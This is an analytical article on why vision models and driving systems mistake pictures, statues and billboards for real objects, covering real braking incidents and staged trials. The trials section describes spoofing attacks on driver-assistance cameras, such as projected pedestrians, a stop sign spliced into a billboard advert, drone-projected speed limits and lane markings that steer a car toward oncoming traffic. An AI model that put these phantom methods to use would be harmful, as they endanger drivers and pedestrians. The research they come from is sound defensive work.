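# Why image classifiers confuse depictions with the things they depict

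## What counts as mistaking a depiction for the real thing

Depiction confusion is the error of treating a picture, statue, toy or other likeness as a real instance of what it shows. In computer vision, it arises when a model labels the likeness as the thing, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a machine acts on that label, as when a car brakes for a figure on a poster or a robot arm tries to grasp an object in a photograph. Cross-depiction failure is the opposite error, in which a model does not recognise an object because it is drawn, painted or carved. Training a model to find horses in oil paintings helps prevent cross-depiction failure, but it makes depiction confusion more likely unless the output also marks the horse as painted.

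A depiction here is a made thing that shows another thing. Photographs, drawings and projections are flat depictions; statues, toys and mannequins are solid ones. "Look-alike" is a wider term that also covers chance resemblances, such as a face in a rock. Under CIDOC CRM, a standard vocabulary for describing museum collections, a thing depicts something else when it "intentionally shows, through its optical qualities or form" a representation of it. The rock doesn't depict a face because nobody shaped it to show one.

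The distinction between a depiction and the real thing depends here on what was in front of the camera, such as a horse or a likeness of one. Everything a vision model receives is already a picture, so even a photograph of a live horse is strictly speaking a flat depiction, but the photograph itself doesn't count as one for this purpose.

### A bronze rider in three systems

Take a photograph of a city square in which a bronze horse and rider stand on a low plinth.

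An image classifier assigns a label to the whole photograph, and in the simplest design it has to take that label from a fixed list. It computes a raw score $z_i$ for every entry on the list and usually converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The share $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence score for label $i$. If the list holds only "horse", "fountain" and "motorbike", with raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 for this photograph, "horse" gets a confidence of 0.95. Adding "statue" to the list with a raw score of 7 lowers the confidence in "horse" to 0.26, although the photograph is the same. The 0.95 only compared "horse" with "fountain" and "motorbike", so it did not indicate whether the horse was alive.

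Even with a longer list of labels, a classifier still has to choose one. "Horse", "statue" and "plinth" all fit the photograph. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), an analysis of the ImageNet collection widely used to train and compare classifiers, found that its photographs often had several valid labels. It also found that non-expert annotators, on average, could not tell the predictions of the best models of the time from the official labels. So some predictions are counted as errors because the benchmark accepts only one label.

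An object detector also marks where each object is, usually by drawing a box around it. Many detectors work from a fixed list too, but newer ones accept free wording. The model that Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe takes any short noun phrase and looks for everything in the image that matches it. Given "person", it estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the photograph at all. Then, for each candidate region $q_i$, it estimates the probability that this region is a match if the phrase does apply. The final score is the product:

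$$\text{score}(q_i) = p(q_i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase applies}) \times p(\text{phrase applies})$$

If the bronze rider gets 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72, and an application with a cut-off at 0.5 draws a "person" box around him. Neither factor measures whether he is alive or made of flesh. Whether a bronze figure counts as a "person" depends on the examples the model learned from, and so on the label rule, which tells annotators what to mark as an object and what to leave out. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase on its own can be ambiguous. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. They collected annotations from three experts for their test images and allowed more than one valid reading in the scoring. "Person" is ambiguous in a similar way when the image shows a bronze rider.

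A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021 and still a common component, matches the two. It turns the photograph into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text internally, and turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, worked with a version that uses 512 numbers. The measure of fit between image embedding $e$ and text embedding $t$ is their cosine similarity,

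$$\cos(e,t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\|e\|\,\|t\|}$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. "A man on a horse" and "a bronze statue of a man on a horse" can both score well against the photograph, because both fit it.

Other vision-language models write their own captions, so they can use the word "statue", though they may not. Cohen and colleagues fed CLIP embeddings to a captioning model and, in one example, moved the embedding of a spider photograph towards those of look-alikes. The caption changed from "A close-up of a spider's web" to "This is a sculpture of a spider". This is a single hand-picked case, but it shows that the captioner had the vocabulary for both answers and that the embedding determined which one it gave.

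### When "person" is an error

A false positive is a report of an object that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is. According to the notes to Open Images' *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*, a large collection of labelled photographs from Google, the higher a machine-made label's score, the less likely it is to be a false positive. For the bronze rider, someone still has to decide whether a person is "there" before the label "person" can be called a false positive.

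A photo search has good reason to count a picture of a person as a match for that person. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) argues that a search starting from a photograph of the Queen of England should return all portraits of her, including the relief on postage stamps. A museum also needs information about the depiction itself. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models images of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator, few of which could be answered with "a man on a horse". The models got all five right for between 2% and 8% of objects, and the error analysis found that their attributions followed the style an object resembled instead of the record of its making. This error is related to depiction confusion because in both cases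 a model goes by what a thing looks like instead of what it is.

A self-driving car uses the box differently, to predict movement. If the label is "person", its planning software allows for the possibility that the rider might get down and step into the lane. A bronze rider will not, so a car that waits for it to move has made a mistake. The car would still have to stop if the statue stood in the road, so the label "obstacle" would be correct even though "pedestrian" is wrong. With a picture, there may be no object to avoid or grasp, as when the robots in *PointVLA* (2025) reached for a photograph of laundry detergent on a screen.

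Whether a low rate of real instances counts as failure depends on what the search is for. Cohen and colleagues used CLIP to search a large set of captioned web images for sixteen kinds of animal and object. When the query was just the name, crowd workers judged that only 23% of the top five results showed a real instance. Adding "a photo of a real" before the name raised the share to 66%. The remaining results were not all depictions, since the workers could also answer "something else". In a safety system, a search that returned real alligators only a quarter of the time would be alarming. But for someone who typed "alligator" to find a picture for a birthday card, a cartoon alligator is a good result.

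The same box is right in a photo album and wrong in a car, which arguably makes the error too ill-defined to count. Benchmarks need one answer per image, so they use a label rule, which may not suit the eventual user. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes one type of error by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of that year, in which the image showed the object as a painting, sketch, plush toy or statue. The benchmark penalized classifiers for not naming the depicted thing. The resulting error rate measures agreement with the label rule. It applies to a car only if the car's designers would have written the same rule, and they presumably would not for statues of people.

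### Three responses to a picture

Researchers on animal cognition have had to separate these cases for their own purposes, because an animal that responds to a picture of food may be doing any of several things. Fagot and Parron (2010), in *Picture Perception in Birds*, distinguish independence, confusion and equivalence. Parron (2018), in *Pictorial Competence in Primates*, defines each of them, and they carry over to vision models fairly directly:

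| Response | What the animal does | Counterpart in a vision model | Output for the bronze rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reacts to colours and shapes, with no link to the object shown | Cross-depiction failure | Neither "horse" nor "person" |
| Confusion | Acts towards the picture as it would towards the object | Depiction confusion | "Person", and the car waits for him to move |
| Equivalence | Links the picture to the object and takes the two as different things | The wanted behaviour | "Statue of a person on a horse" |

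In the clearest experiment on this confusion, Parron, Call and Fagot (2008, *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons*) trained 55 baboons that had never seen a picture to grasp a slice of banana rather than a pebble. When then offered a photograph of the banana alongside either a real pebble or a photograph of one, the baboons preferred the banana photograph and often ate it. But when offered a real slice and its photograph, they told the two apart accurately. The researchers concluded that the baboons took the photograph for a banana, though a poor example of one.

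A detector can likewise score every bronze rider below every living one and still put a box around the bronze, because a score of 0.72 clears the cut-off even if a living rider would have scored 0.95. The detector would pass a test that compares its scores for a statue and a person side by side, but the car encounters the statue with no person there for comparison.

Independence applies less neatly to classifiers because, in the animal experiments, it covers successes as well as failures. Parron describes capuchin monkeys that sorted photographs of humans from other photographs by the amount of red, since the human set happened to contain more red pixels. A classifier could similarly get "statue" right from green patina or the edge of a plinth, without connecting the statue to the horse or rider it depicts. Its answer would look like equivalence until someone tested it on a statue without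 those cues.

Confusion and equivalence are also hard to tell apart from responses alone. *Visual Perception of Photographs of Rotated 3D Objects in Goldfish (Carassius auratus)* points out, following Fagot and Parron, that many studies claiming to have found equivalence in animals used methods that may not be able to separate it from confusion. An animal that matches a photograph to the right object has shown that it connects the two, but it would do so in either case. The same holds for a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a photograph contains a horse. Showing equivalence takes a further question, or an action that would differ between a bronze horse and a live one. Open Images can record this distinction because each box has a field called "IsDepiction" in addition to its class name. Annotators set it to 1 when the object is "not a real physical instance", to 0 when it is one,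 and to −1 when they do not know. A box labeled "Horse" with this field set to 1 roughly expresses equivalence.

Animals and people need experience to reach equivalence. Langbein, Eggert and Siebert (2025), in *Training and transfer test to study the referential understanding of conspecific photographs*, treat confusion as the starting point for an animal new to pictures. They put the age at which children in Western societies begin to understand images as representations at about two and a half, after suitable experience. The parallel with machines is limited, because the baboons had handled real bananas before they saw a photograph of one, while a classifier trained only on image files has only ever received pictures. It has no earlier contact with real horses that could lead it to confuse a statue with one. The three terms describe what a system does with a depiction and don't specify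 what happens inside the system.

### Flat pictures, solid figures and copied signs

A depiction can be told from the real thing by what it lacks, and a flat depiction lacks depth. A rider on a poster or screen lies in a single plane, so a sensor that measures distance will find a flat surface where a real body would be rounded. Researchers on driving systems call a projected or displayed image without depth a phantom when such a system takes it for a real object. A life-size cardboard cut-out fits less neatly with these cases, since it is flat but has the outline of a person and stands up by itself.

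The bronze rider is three-dimensional. It casts a shadow and blocks the way, and a distance sensor will detect a human shape of human size. It lacks movement, body heat and the surface of skin and cloth, but a camera also picks up little of these from a living person who stands still in a heavy coat on a cold day. A remedy that works on posters may therefore do nothing for statues and mannequins.

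Copying a sign is different from depicting an object. CIDOC CRM does not count inscriptions, or any other encoding of information, as depicting. For example, a printed copy of the word "stop" is another instance of the word, not a picture of it in the way that a bronze horse is a likeness of a horse. A stop sign is mostly of this kind, since it is a flat red octagon with a word on it. A full-size print of one on a billboard looks like a working sign, and its flatness doesn't distinguish it because the working sign is flat too. The print differs only in that nobody with the authority to do so has placed it at a junction.

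Even a genuine sign can lack those. When a maintenance truck carries a metal stop sign on its back, on the way to be installed, the driver behind it has no duty to stop. A detector that labels it "stop sign" is correct by any sensible label rule, and arguably so is one that gives the billboard the same label. The error is to infer "this car must stop" from "there is a stop sign". Inspecting the octagon more closely can't prevent that error, because the evidence lies around the sign, in the edges of the billboard, the movement of the truck, or a map that shows no junction there.

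## Reports from deployed systems

Cars on public roads have braked for pictures of people, vans and stop signs. The accounts come from car owners, an adviser to the British government, a man in a printed T-shirt and one manufacturer that investigated its own car, so their reliability varies considerably.

| When | Machine | What the picture showed | What the machine did | Who linked the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
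| Apparently September 2020 | Teslas in Sydney | A radio host, on the backs of buses | Braked | A YouTube video and the host himself |
| April 2021 | Tesla Model 3 | A stop sign, on a billboard | Braked to a full stop | The owner, with a video |
| May 2023 | Li Auto L7 | A sprinter, on a billboard | Made an emergency stop | Chinese press |
| By May 2024 | Li Auto L9 Pro | One or more vans, on a billboard | Braked on an expressway, and another car hit it from behind | The owner, then Li Auto |
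| Unknown, disclosed early 2026 | A driverless car of unnamed make | Film actors, on the side of a bus | Made an emergency stop | John McDermid, a government adviser |
| Date not given | Waymo robotaxis in Arizona | A stop sign, on a T-shirt | Stopped | The man in the T-shirt |

### Stop signs on a billboard and a T-shirt

Andy Weedman, who owns a Tesla Model 3, wrote on 14 April 2021 that his car kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard there with a large stop sign printed on it. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a video he then posted, in which the car brakes from 35 miles per hour to a stop in its lane with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on.

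Repeated stops are better evidence than a single stop that the car was reacting to the billboard. Glare or an animal at the roadside might explain one hard stop, but probably not several at the same place on different drives. Something else about the place, such as an error in the car's map, could still explain them all. To test whether the billboard was the cause, Weedman would have had to cover it and drive past again.

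If the billboard was the cause, obeying only stop signs on posts at known junctions could prevent the error. But the system would then ignore other stop signs that drivers must obey, such as those on the folding arms of American school buses and those held by crossing guards.

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. It describes a demonstration in which Jason Carr, a content creator, wore a shirt with a stop sign on it and got Waymo's driverless taxis to stop. The monitor classes the event as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but had not. A T-shirt gives nobody the authority to stop traffic, but a person at the roadside with a red octagon on the chest looks much more like a crossing guard than a billboard does, so the surroundings give the car less help. A robotaxi may also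 stop for a man near the road whatever he is wearing. The entry doesn't mention a pass in a plain shirt, which would have shown whether the octagon mattered.

A Tesla also slowed and stopped unexpectedly when Autopilot identified a roadside Burger King logo as a stop sign, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). The stop caused no harm, and Burger King built a marketing campaign on it. The logo resembles a stop sign by chance and doesn't depict or copy one, which makes Weedman's case harder to interpret. If a logo is enough to set off the response, the detector may be reacting to fairly coarse features of colour and shape, and a faithful copy of the sign would set it off for the same reason. Neither stop shows that pictures pose a separate difficulty for the system.

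### Life-size actors on a bus

In early 2026 John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop because of an advertisement on the side of a bus. The life-size ad for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* showed its actors, and the car's software registered them as a group of people in the road. "To an AI, it was human beings," McDermid said at the Science Media Centre in London, as reported by the *Daily Telegraph*. He also warned that stops like this could add to the danger because they surprise human drivers behind.

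McDermid gave no date for the stop. The film came out in 2015, and film posters seldom stay on buses for long after a release, so the stop probably happened that year or soon after. This estimate could be wrong if the poster was old or the bus was parked at a test site. If it is right, the software was about a decade old when newspapers reported the story, and the stop is weak evidence about the cars that companies were preparing for London in 2026.

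McDermid didn't name the maker either. The headline of Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo, but the article acknowledges that he never mentioned the company. It also notes that Waymo was known as Google's self-driving car project until December 2016. Its remaining argument is that he told the story just as Waymo was about to start trials in London, but that timing only gives a journalist a reason to print the story and isn't evidence of whose car it was.

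The other retellings add little. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which follows the *Telegraph*, names no maker or place and mentions no injuries. Antena 3, a Romanian news outlet that follows the *Express*, says the car stopped in a London street and attributes the account to researchers at York. All three articles appear to go back to McDermid, so they count as one source. Given his position, he probably heard about a real event from people who knew about it, but the articles don't explain how he learned of it.

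The bus was real, so a sensor that measures distance would have found a solid surface where the actors seemed to stand. To interpret the scene correctly, the car would have had to detect that the surface was flat, or that it moved with the wheels and windows around it. It would still have had to avoid the bus, but a car can often drive past a bus in places where it should brake for people.

A similar story from Sydney has weaker support. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* reports that Teslas on Autopilot braked for the face of Ben Fordham, a radio presenter, on the backs of buses. The evidence is a video that David Jones posted to YouTube on 27 September, apparently in 2020, and Fordham's explanation on his show that the car "thinks that I'm a pedestrian as opposed to a poster". Fordham had no inside knowledge of the software. A car following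 a bus also has to brake whenever the bus does, so braking alone is very weak evidence that the car mistook the poster for a pedestrian.

Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) offers a general explanation for why a driving system would respond to a poster in this way. Driving systems sort the world into a few abstract categories, such as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and trucks, and count "every human-shaped blob" on the video as a pedestrian. The short list of labels is again the problem, because a system with no label for "picture of a person" uses the closest label it has.

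If this explanation were literally true and the cars treated every human shape as a pedestrian in the road, though, they would stop far more often than they do. City streets are full of posters with people on them, and Antena 3 reports that Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Something must prevent most of the errors, perhaps a check on distance or on whether the figure is in the car's path, or perhaps examples of posters in the training data. It isn't clear from the incident reports which of these it is, or why it failed in the few cases that became public.

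### A van above the expressway

In the best-documented case, the manufacturer agreed that its car had made the error. A driver from Xiangyang, in China's Hubei province, wrote on social media that his Li Auto L9 had braked abruptly on a highway and that the car behind had run into it. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* describes a video in which the L9, travelling at just under 50 miles per hour on the G70 Expressway, slows sharply as it passes under a billboard advertising vans. The owner demanded 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) in compensation.

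Li Auto investigated the crash and found that its system had mistaken the vehicle on the billboard for a real one parked ahead, according to Yicai's *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* (14 May 2024). The company promised to improve the software. Its admission is stronger evidence than videos, because a carmaker has good reason to blame something else for a crash and can presumably read data from the car that outsiders can't. The traffic police still held the owner fully responsible for the collision.

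The details changed as the story spread. Yicai describes a truck on a roadside billboard. 海峡都市报 (2024), a Chinese newspaper that printed the story a day earlier, describes a small Wuling van on a board high above the road, and the English-language accounts describe two vans. The newspaper also reports the owner's account that two airbags went off and that there were light injuries to the hands and face, whereas the Australian site CarExpert reports no injuries.

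The reports also disagree about whether the car had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and should register a flat board as flat. The car very likely had none, so the case is not evidence that a billboard can fool lidar. According to 海峡都市报, Li Auto's customer service told reporters that the car was an L9 Pro, which recognises obstacles ahead with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. The newspaper lists ten cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors as that version's equipment. CarExpert, however, writes that the car's lidar detected the two vans, and Carscoops calls the accident bizarre because it happened despite lidar. The Autopian also writes that the car's redundant sensors didn't help, but notes in a picture caption that the cheaper versions of the L9 come without lidar.

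The car did have radar, which raises the question of why the radar didn't overrule the camera. An expert who spoke to Yicai said that millimetre-wave radar is precise but less sensitive to things that stand still. A parked van stands still, so a weak or missing radar echo says little about whether one is there. In Bayesian terms, the odds of a van after a silent radar are the odds from the camera multiplied by a ratio:

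$$\frac{P(\text{van} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{no van} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{van})}{P(\text{no van})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{van})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{no van})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera image implies odds of nine to one that a van is in the lane, and that the radar never detects anything when the lane is empty. If the radar misses half of all parked vans, the lack of a radar detection lowers the odds to 4.5 to one, which is still an 82% chance of a van. If it misses only one parked van in a hundred, the chance falls to 8%. A system with the poorer radar would therefore have some reason to brake. There is no public information on whether the L9 combined its sensors in anything like this way.

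海峡都市报 reports that a developer of self-driving systems told the reporters the error looked elementary but was fairly common in driver assistance. He mentioned that checking where an object meets the ground catches some of these errors. A real van's wheels touch the road, unlike those of a van pictured on an overhead board. This should be an easy test on a flat road, because anything mounted higher than the camera appears above the horizon, where a parked van's wheels can't be. The test gets weaker on a climb, because the road ahead also rises in the image.

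A Li Auto car had made a similar error in May 2023, when an L7 on an ordinary trunk road made an emergency stop for a billboard showing the sprinter Su Bingtian. It is unclear from the reports whether the company had still not fixed the error a year later, or had fixed it for pictures of people but not for pictures of vans. Yicai also reports that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents because of the limits of driver assistance, but it gives no details, so some of these accidents may not have involved pictures.

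The accounts also disagree about which function braked. The Chinese newspaper reports that the driver was using assisted driving, in which the car controls its own speed. The Autopian attributes the stop to automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function that brakes when it calculates that a crash is near, and imagines the driver doing fine until it activated. The difference matters for preventing similar cases, because a driver can choose not to use assisted driving on a road full of billboards, whereas emergency braking is meant for situations drivers don't plan for.

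### Pedestrians in an empty cemetery

Another story about the L9 often comes up alongside the billboard. CarNewsChina's *Li L9 ADAS system detected ‘ghosts’ near a cemetery in China* (2023) reports that an owner drove to a cemetery shortly before Tomb Sweeping Day in 2023, when Chinese families visit the graves of their ancestors. The car's screen showed a crowd, including people on bicycles, though nobody was there. Li Auto replied that the cause was the limits of sensor recognition, not anything supernatural. Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery* describes a similar video from January 2023, in which a Li Auto screen showed someone chasing the car from behind.

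It is doubtful that these false positives belong with the billboards, because nobody established what the software had labelled as people. It may have been upright gravestones of roughly human height, which would be chance look-alikes, or depictions, either flat portraits on the stones or solid carved figures. It could also have been sensor noise, which seems the most likely explanation for a pursuer on an empty road. According to Pandaily, the L9 has a lidar with 128 laser lines, so measuring distance did not prevent the error, whatever the cause was. The accounts describe figures on a display but no braking. A driving system can display a doubtful detection and still give it too little weight to act on.

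### What the reports leave open

One sound case is enough to show that depiction confusion happens outside the laboratory, and Li Auto's finding about its own car is such a case. The confusion also led to a crash, because the L9 braked when nothing was in its way and another car hit it.

A crash in Gothenburg involved no picture, but it shows more clearly how hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision, because the operator worked out the speeds and times. On 25 May 2026, a self-driving bus run by the company Vy braked hard as an oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* draws on Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport authority released. The bus went from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind, moving at 28 km/h, hit it at about 22 km/h. If the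 bus slowed evenly, it covered about 10.7 metres while stopping. A tram that kept its speed would have covered 22 metres in that time, closing nearly the whole gap. Nobody was seriously hurt. Vy concluded that the tram had probably followed too closely but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. It put much less blame on the braking vehicle than the police in Hubei put on the owner of the L9.

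Incident reports can't give a rate. The number of public reports, $R$, depends on three things:

$$R = N \times p \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of times cars pass a depiction, $p$ is the chance that a car brakes for it, and $r$ is the chance that such a stop becomes public. Only $R$, the number of public reports, is known, and it is small. Suppose cars passed depictions ten million times and five false stops were reported. If one false stop in ten became public, cars braked once in every 200,000 passes. If one in a thousand did, they braked once in every 2,000 passes, which could mean every few days for a car in a city.

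There are reasons to think $r$ is low. Weedman needed several drives to notice the billboard, and a driver who passes only once will probably attribute the braking to a glitch. An ordinary poster is also less newsworthy than a film star or a famous sprinter. But an owner who has just had a crash has a motive to blame a billboard, so some reports may describe depiction confusion that never happened. More coverage doesn't solve either problem when most of it repeats one source.

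It is just as hard to tell from the reports which component failed. Before a car brakes for a picture, its software has to detect an object, estimate how far away and how high up it is, decide whether it is in the way, and choose to brake. An error at any of these steps can produce the same hard stop, and "mistook an advertisement for a real vehicle" could describe most of these errors. The L9 may have had a poor detector, or a reasonable detector but a poor estimate of how high up the advertisement was.

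Official files can also leave out what happened. On 23 October 2025, one of Vy's autonomous buses had an incident during a test drive in Gothenburg, in good weather and at low speed, with a technician from the software supplier Adastec on board. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* describes the file that followed. The file mentions a damage claim and a lidar mount that needed replacing, but not the event itself. Vy asked Adastec how the fault could be narrowed down to obstacle avoidance alone, but the column for Adastec's answers is empty in the released copy.

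## Physical trials with cars and robots

In a staged trial, unlike a reported incident, the experimenter chooses the picture, knows what else is on the road and can repeat the run. A trial can therefore show whether the picture caused the behaviour, but only if the experimenter also runs the machine without the picture for comparison. Published accounts seldom mention such a run.

### A projected pedestrian and a half-second stop sign

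In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630. The Mobileye is a camera unit that informs the driver but doesn't control the car.

The researchers closed a road with the local authorities' permission and projected an image of a pedestrian onto it in front of a Tesla Model X with version 2.5 of the company's on-board hardware (HW 2.5). The cruise control was set to 18 miles per hour. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 miles per hour by itself. There was nothing on the road to avoid, unlike in McDermid's story, where there was a bus behind the life-size film actors.

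The dashboard display is more informative than the braking, which doesn't show which component failed. If a pedestrian appears on the display, the detector made the error before the planning software chose to brake.

Slowing by four miles per hour is a mild response to a person lying in or crossing the car's path. The software may have given the detection only moderate weight, or the projection may have become less convincing as the car got closer. The car may also have slowed further after the researchers recorded the dashboard speed of 14 mph.

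The second demonstration used a Model X with the newer HW 3. A 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road stood in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advert in which the researchers had inserted a stop sign for half a second. Autopilot stopped the car, and a stop sign appeared on the dashboard. This is weaker evidence than the pedestrian trial, because a television in the middle of the road is a real obstacle, and a car might brake for it whatever is on the screen. The stop sign on the dashboard counts against that explanation, but repeating the drive with the unaltered advert would be a better test.

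The researchers also measured how long a stop sign had to be visible, using a projector and a white screen two metres in front of the car. The Tesla detected every sign that stayed up for longer than 416 milliseconds. How much this 100% is worth depends on the number of showings, which fell as the signs stayed up longer: a sign lasting 11 frames, at 24 frames per second, appeared 14 times, and a sign lasting a full second appeared once. If all $n$ showings succeed, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run one time in twenty is

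$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 14 showings this is 19%, so the car could have missed nearly one in five signs shown for that long without the test revealing it. Pooling the 105 showings above 416 milliseconds lowers the figure to about 3%. But all 105 took place in front of one car and one screen, so they don't provide a detection rate for billboards along a road.

Public accounts give different figures. According to the summary on the researchers' website, a sign lasting 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. A press report that Schneier quotes in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device and 420 milliseconds for the Tesla. The press figures fit the measurements, so the website probably attributed the Mobileye figure to the Tesla by mistake.

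The researchers attribute the errors to feature matching. A projected pedestrian has the outline, edges and colours of a real one, and the training images included no projections labelled as something to ignore. This explanation is plausible, but the trials didn't test it, because they varied what was in front of the car without changing the detector's training data. The researchers also trained a separate checker, GhostBusters, to recognise phantoms from camera images. This suggests that the images contain usable cues, but it doesn't explain why Tesla's detector failed to use them.

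### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The HW 2.5 car had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but a patch of light on the road has no solid body for them to detect. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it treats a visual detection as real even if the other sensors don't confirm it.

Such a policy can be reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is there, $M$ the cost of hitting one and $B$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

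$$pM > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%. In the invented example for the Li Auto L9, a good radar that detected nothing lowered the probability that the van was real from 90% to 8%, and a car with this threshold would still brake at 8%. To lower the probability of a pedestrian from 90% to below 0.1% by detecting nothing, the radar would have to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 9,000.

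So the radar could have worked as designed and still not prevented the braking. This argument depends, though, on how the harm from a needless stop compares with the harm from failing to stop when necessary. A needless stop at 18 miles per hour on a closed road does almost no harm, but on an expressway with another car close behind, it can cause a crash, as it did for the L9. A sensible threshold for braking would probably be higher there. No evidence is available on whether Tesla's software adjusted its threshold for speed or traffic.

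The ultrasonic sensors could contribute even less. They are parking sensors with a range of a few metres, and a car at 18 miles per hour covers eight metres in a second, so the decision whether to brake had to come before they could have shown that nothing was there.

### The manufacturers' replies

Nassi and colleagues kept both companies informed by email from early May to October 2019. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car with a manually altered internal configuration. The researchers had turned on an experimental stop-sign recognition function, but they replied that it didn't affect the sudden braking or another trial in which projected lane markings led the car to steer towards oncoming traffic. If they are right, Tesla's objection applies only to their early stop-sign demonstration, which they left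 out of the paper for this reason, and not to the pedestrian trial.

Mobileye responded to a different trial, in which researchers used a drone to project a speed limit of 90 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, and the Mobileye 630 in a Renault Captur accepted it (Americans for BGU, *Drone With a Projector Successfully Trolls Car's AI*, 2019). Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the company's executives, on a later conference call with its reporter, did not count the trial as spoofing because they reserve that word for inputs that a human wouldn't recognise as an attack.

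Accounts of the affair often quote Mobileye as saying that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". Threatpost reports that the company told the researchers this, but in Ars Technica nearly the same words are the reporter's summary of the call. They are probably a fair account of Mobileye's position, but it's doubtful that they are a quotation.

That position has some merit. A projected "90" is another copy of the sign, not just a likeness of it, so a system whose only job is to read signs has read this one correctly. But the driver then gets a speed limit three times the real one, from a sign that no road authority put there. The defence wouldn't work at all for the pedestrian on the Tesla's dashboard, because a projected person is only a likeness of a person.

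### A photograph on a conveyor belt

In 2025, *PointVLA* reported a trial with robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two arms had learned to pack laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt into a box. The researchers then replaced the detergent on the belt with a screen showing its photograph. From the side it was obviously a screen, but through the camera above the belt it looked much like the real product.

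OpenVLA and DexVLA, two models that work from ordinary camera images, both tried to grasp the photograph, and DexVLA did so repeatedly. PointVLA, which also receives measured points in three-dimensional space, did not reach for it. The text describes these outcomes without giving the number of trials.

DexVLA is the useful comparison because PointVLA is DexVLA with the three-dimensional points added. OpenVLA's attempt is harder to interpret because it was unreliable with real detergent too. It completed the first of five steps in the ordinary packing task in only 3 of 11 runs, while DexVLA and PointVLA each completed that step in 9 of 11.

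PointVLA failed at the first step in two runs with real detergent, so a single run in which it left the photograph alone would prove little. The researchers conclude that it recognised the space as empty, but it would have behaved the same way if it had frozen because the screen on the belt was unfamiliar. Putting a real bottle next to the screen would distinguish these explanations, because a frozen robot would leave the bottle alone too.

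DexVLA's repeated attempts to grasp a photograph of a bottle make some sense. When a real bottle slips out of the gripper, it stays on the belt, and the right response is to try again. After a failed grasp at a photograph, the camera still shows a bottle, so nothing in the image distinguishes the photograph from a real bottle that slipped.

Another trial in the same work suggests that the error has more to do with distance than with pictures. The robots had learned to pick up bread from foam 3 millimetres thick, which the researchers replaced with foam 52 millimetres thick. The models without three-dimensional input reached for the real bread at its old height and failed, while PointVLA adjusted and picked it up. A robot that reaches for a photograph may also be misjudging where a surface is. If so, three-dimensional input would not help with a solid likeness, since an empty display bottle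 occupies the same space as a full one.

### A wall painted as a road

In the trials described so far, machines reacted to depictions of things that weren't there. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes YouTube videos, tested whether a depiction could hide a real obstacle. He put a foam wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road behind it, as in the Road Runner cartoons. A car that mistook the picture for the road would drive into the wall.

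A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall without slowing down, while a Lexus with lidar made by Luminar stopped. The wall was the last of six tests, and the Lexus avoided a collision in all six, as The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports.

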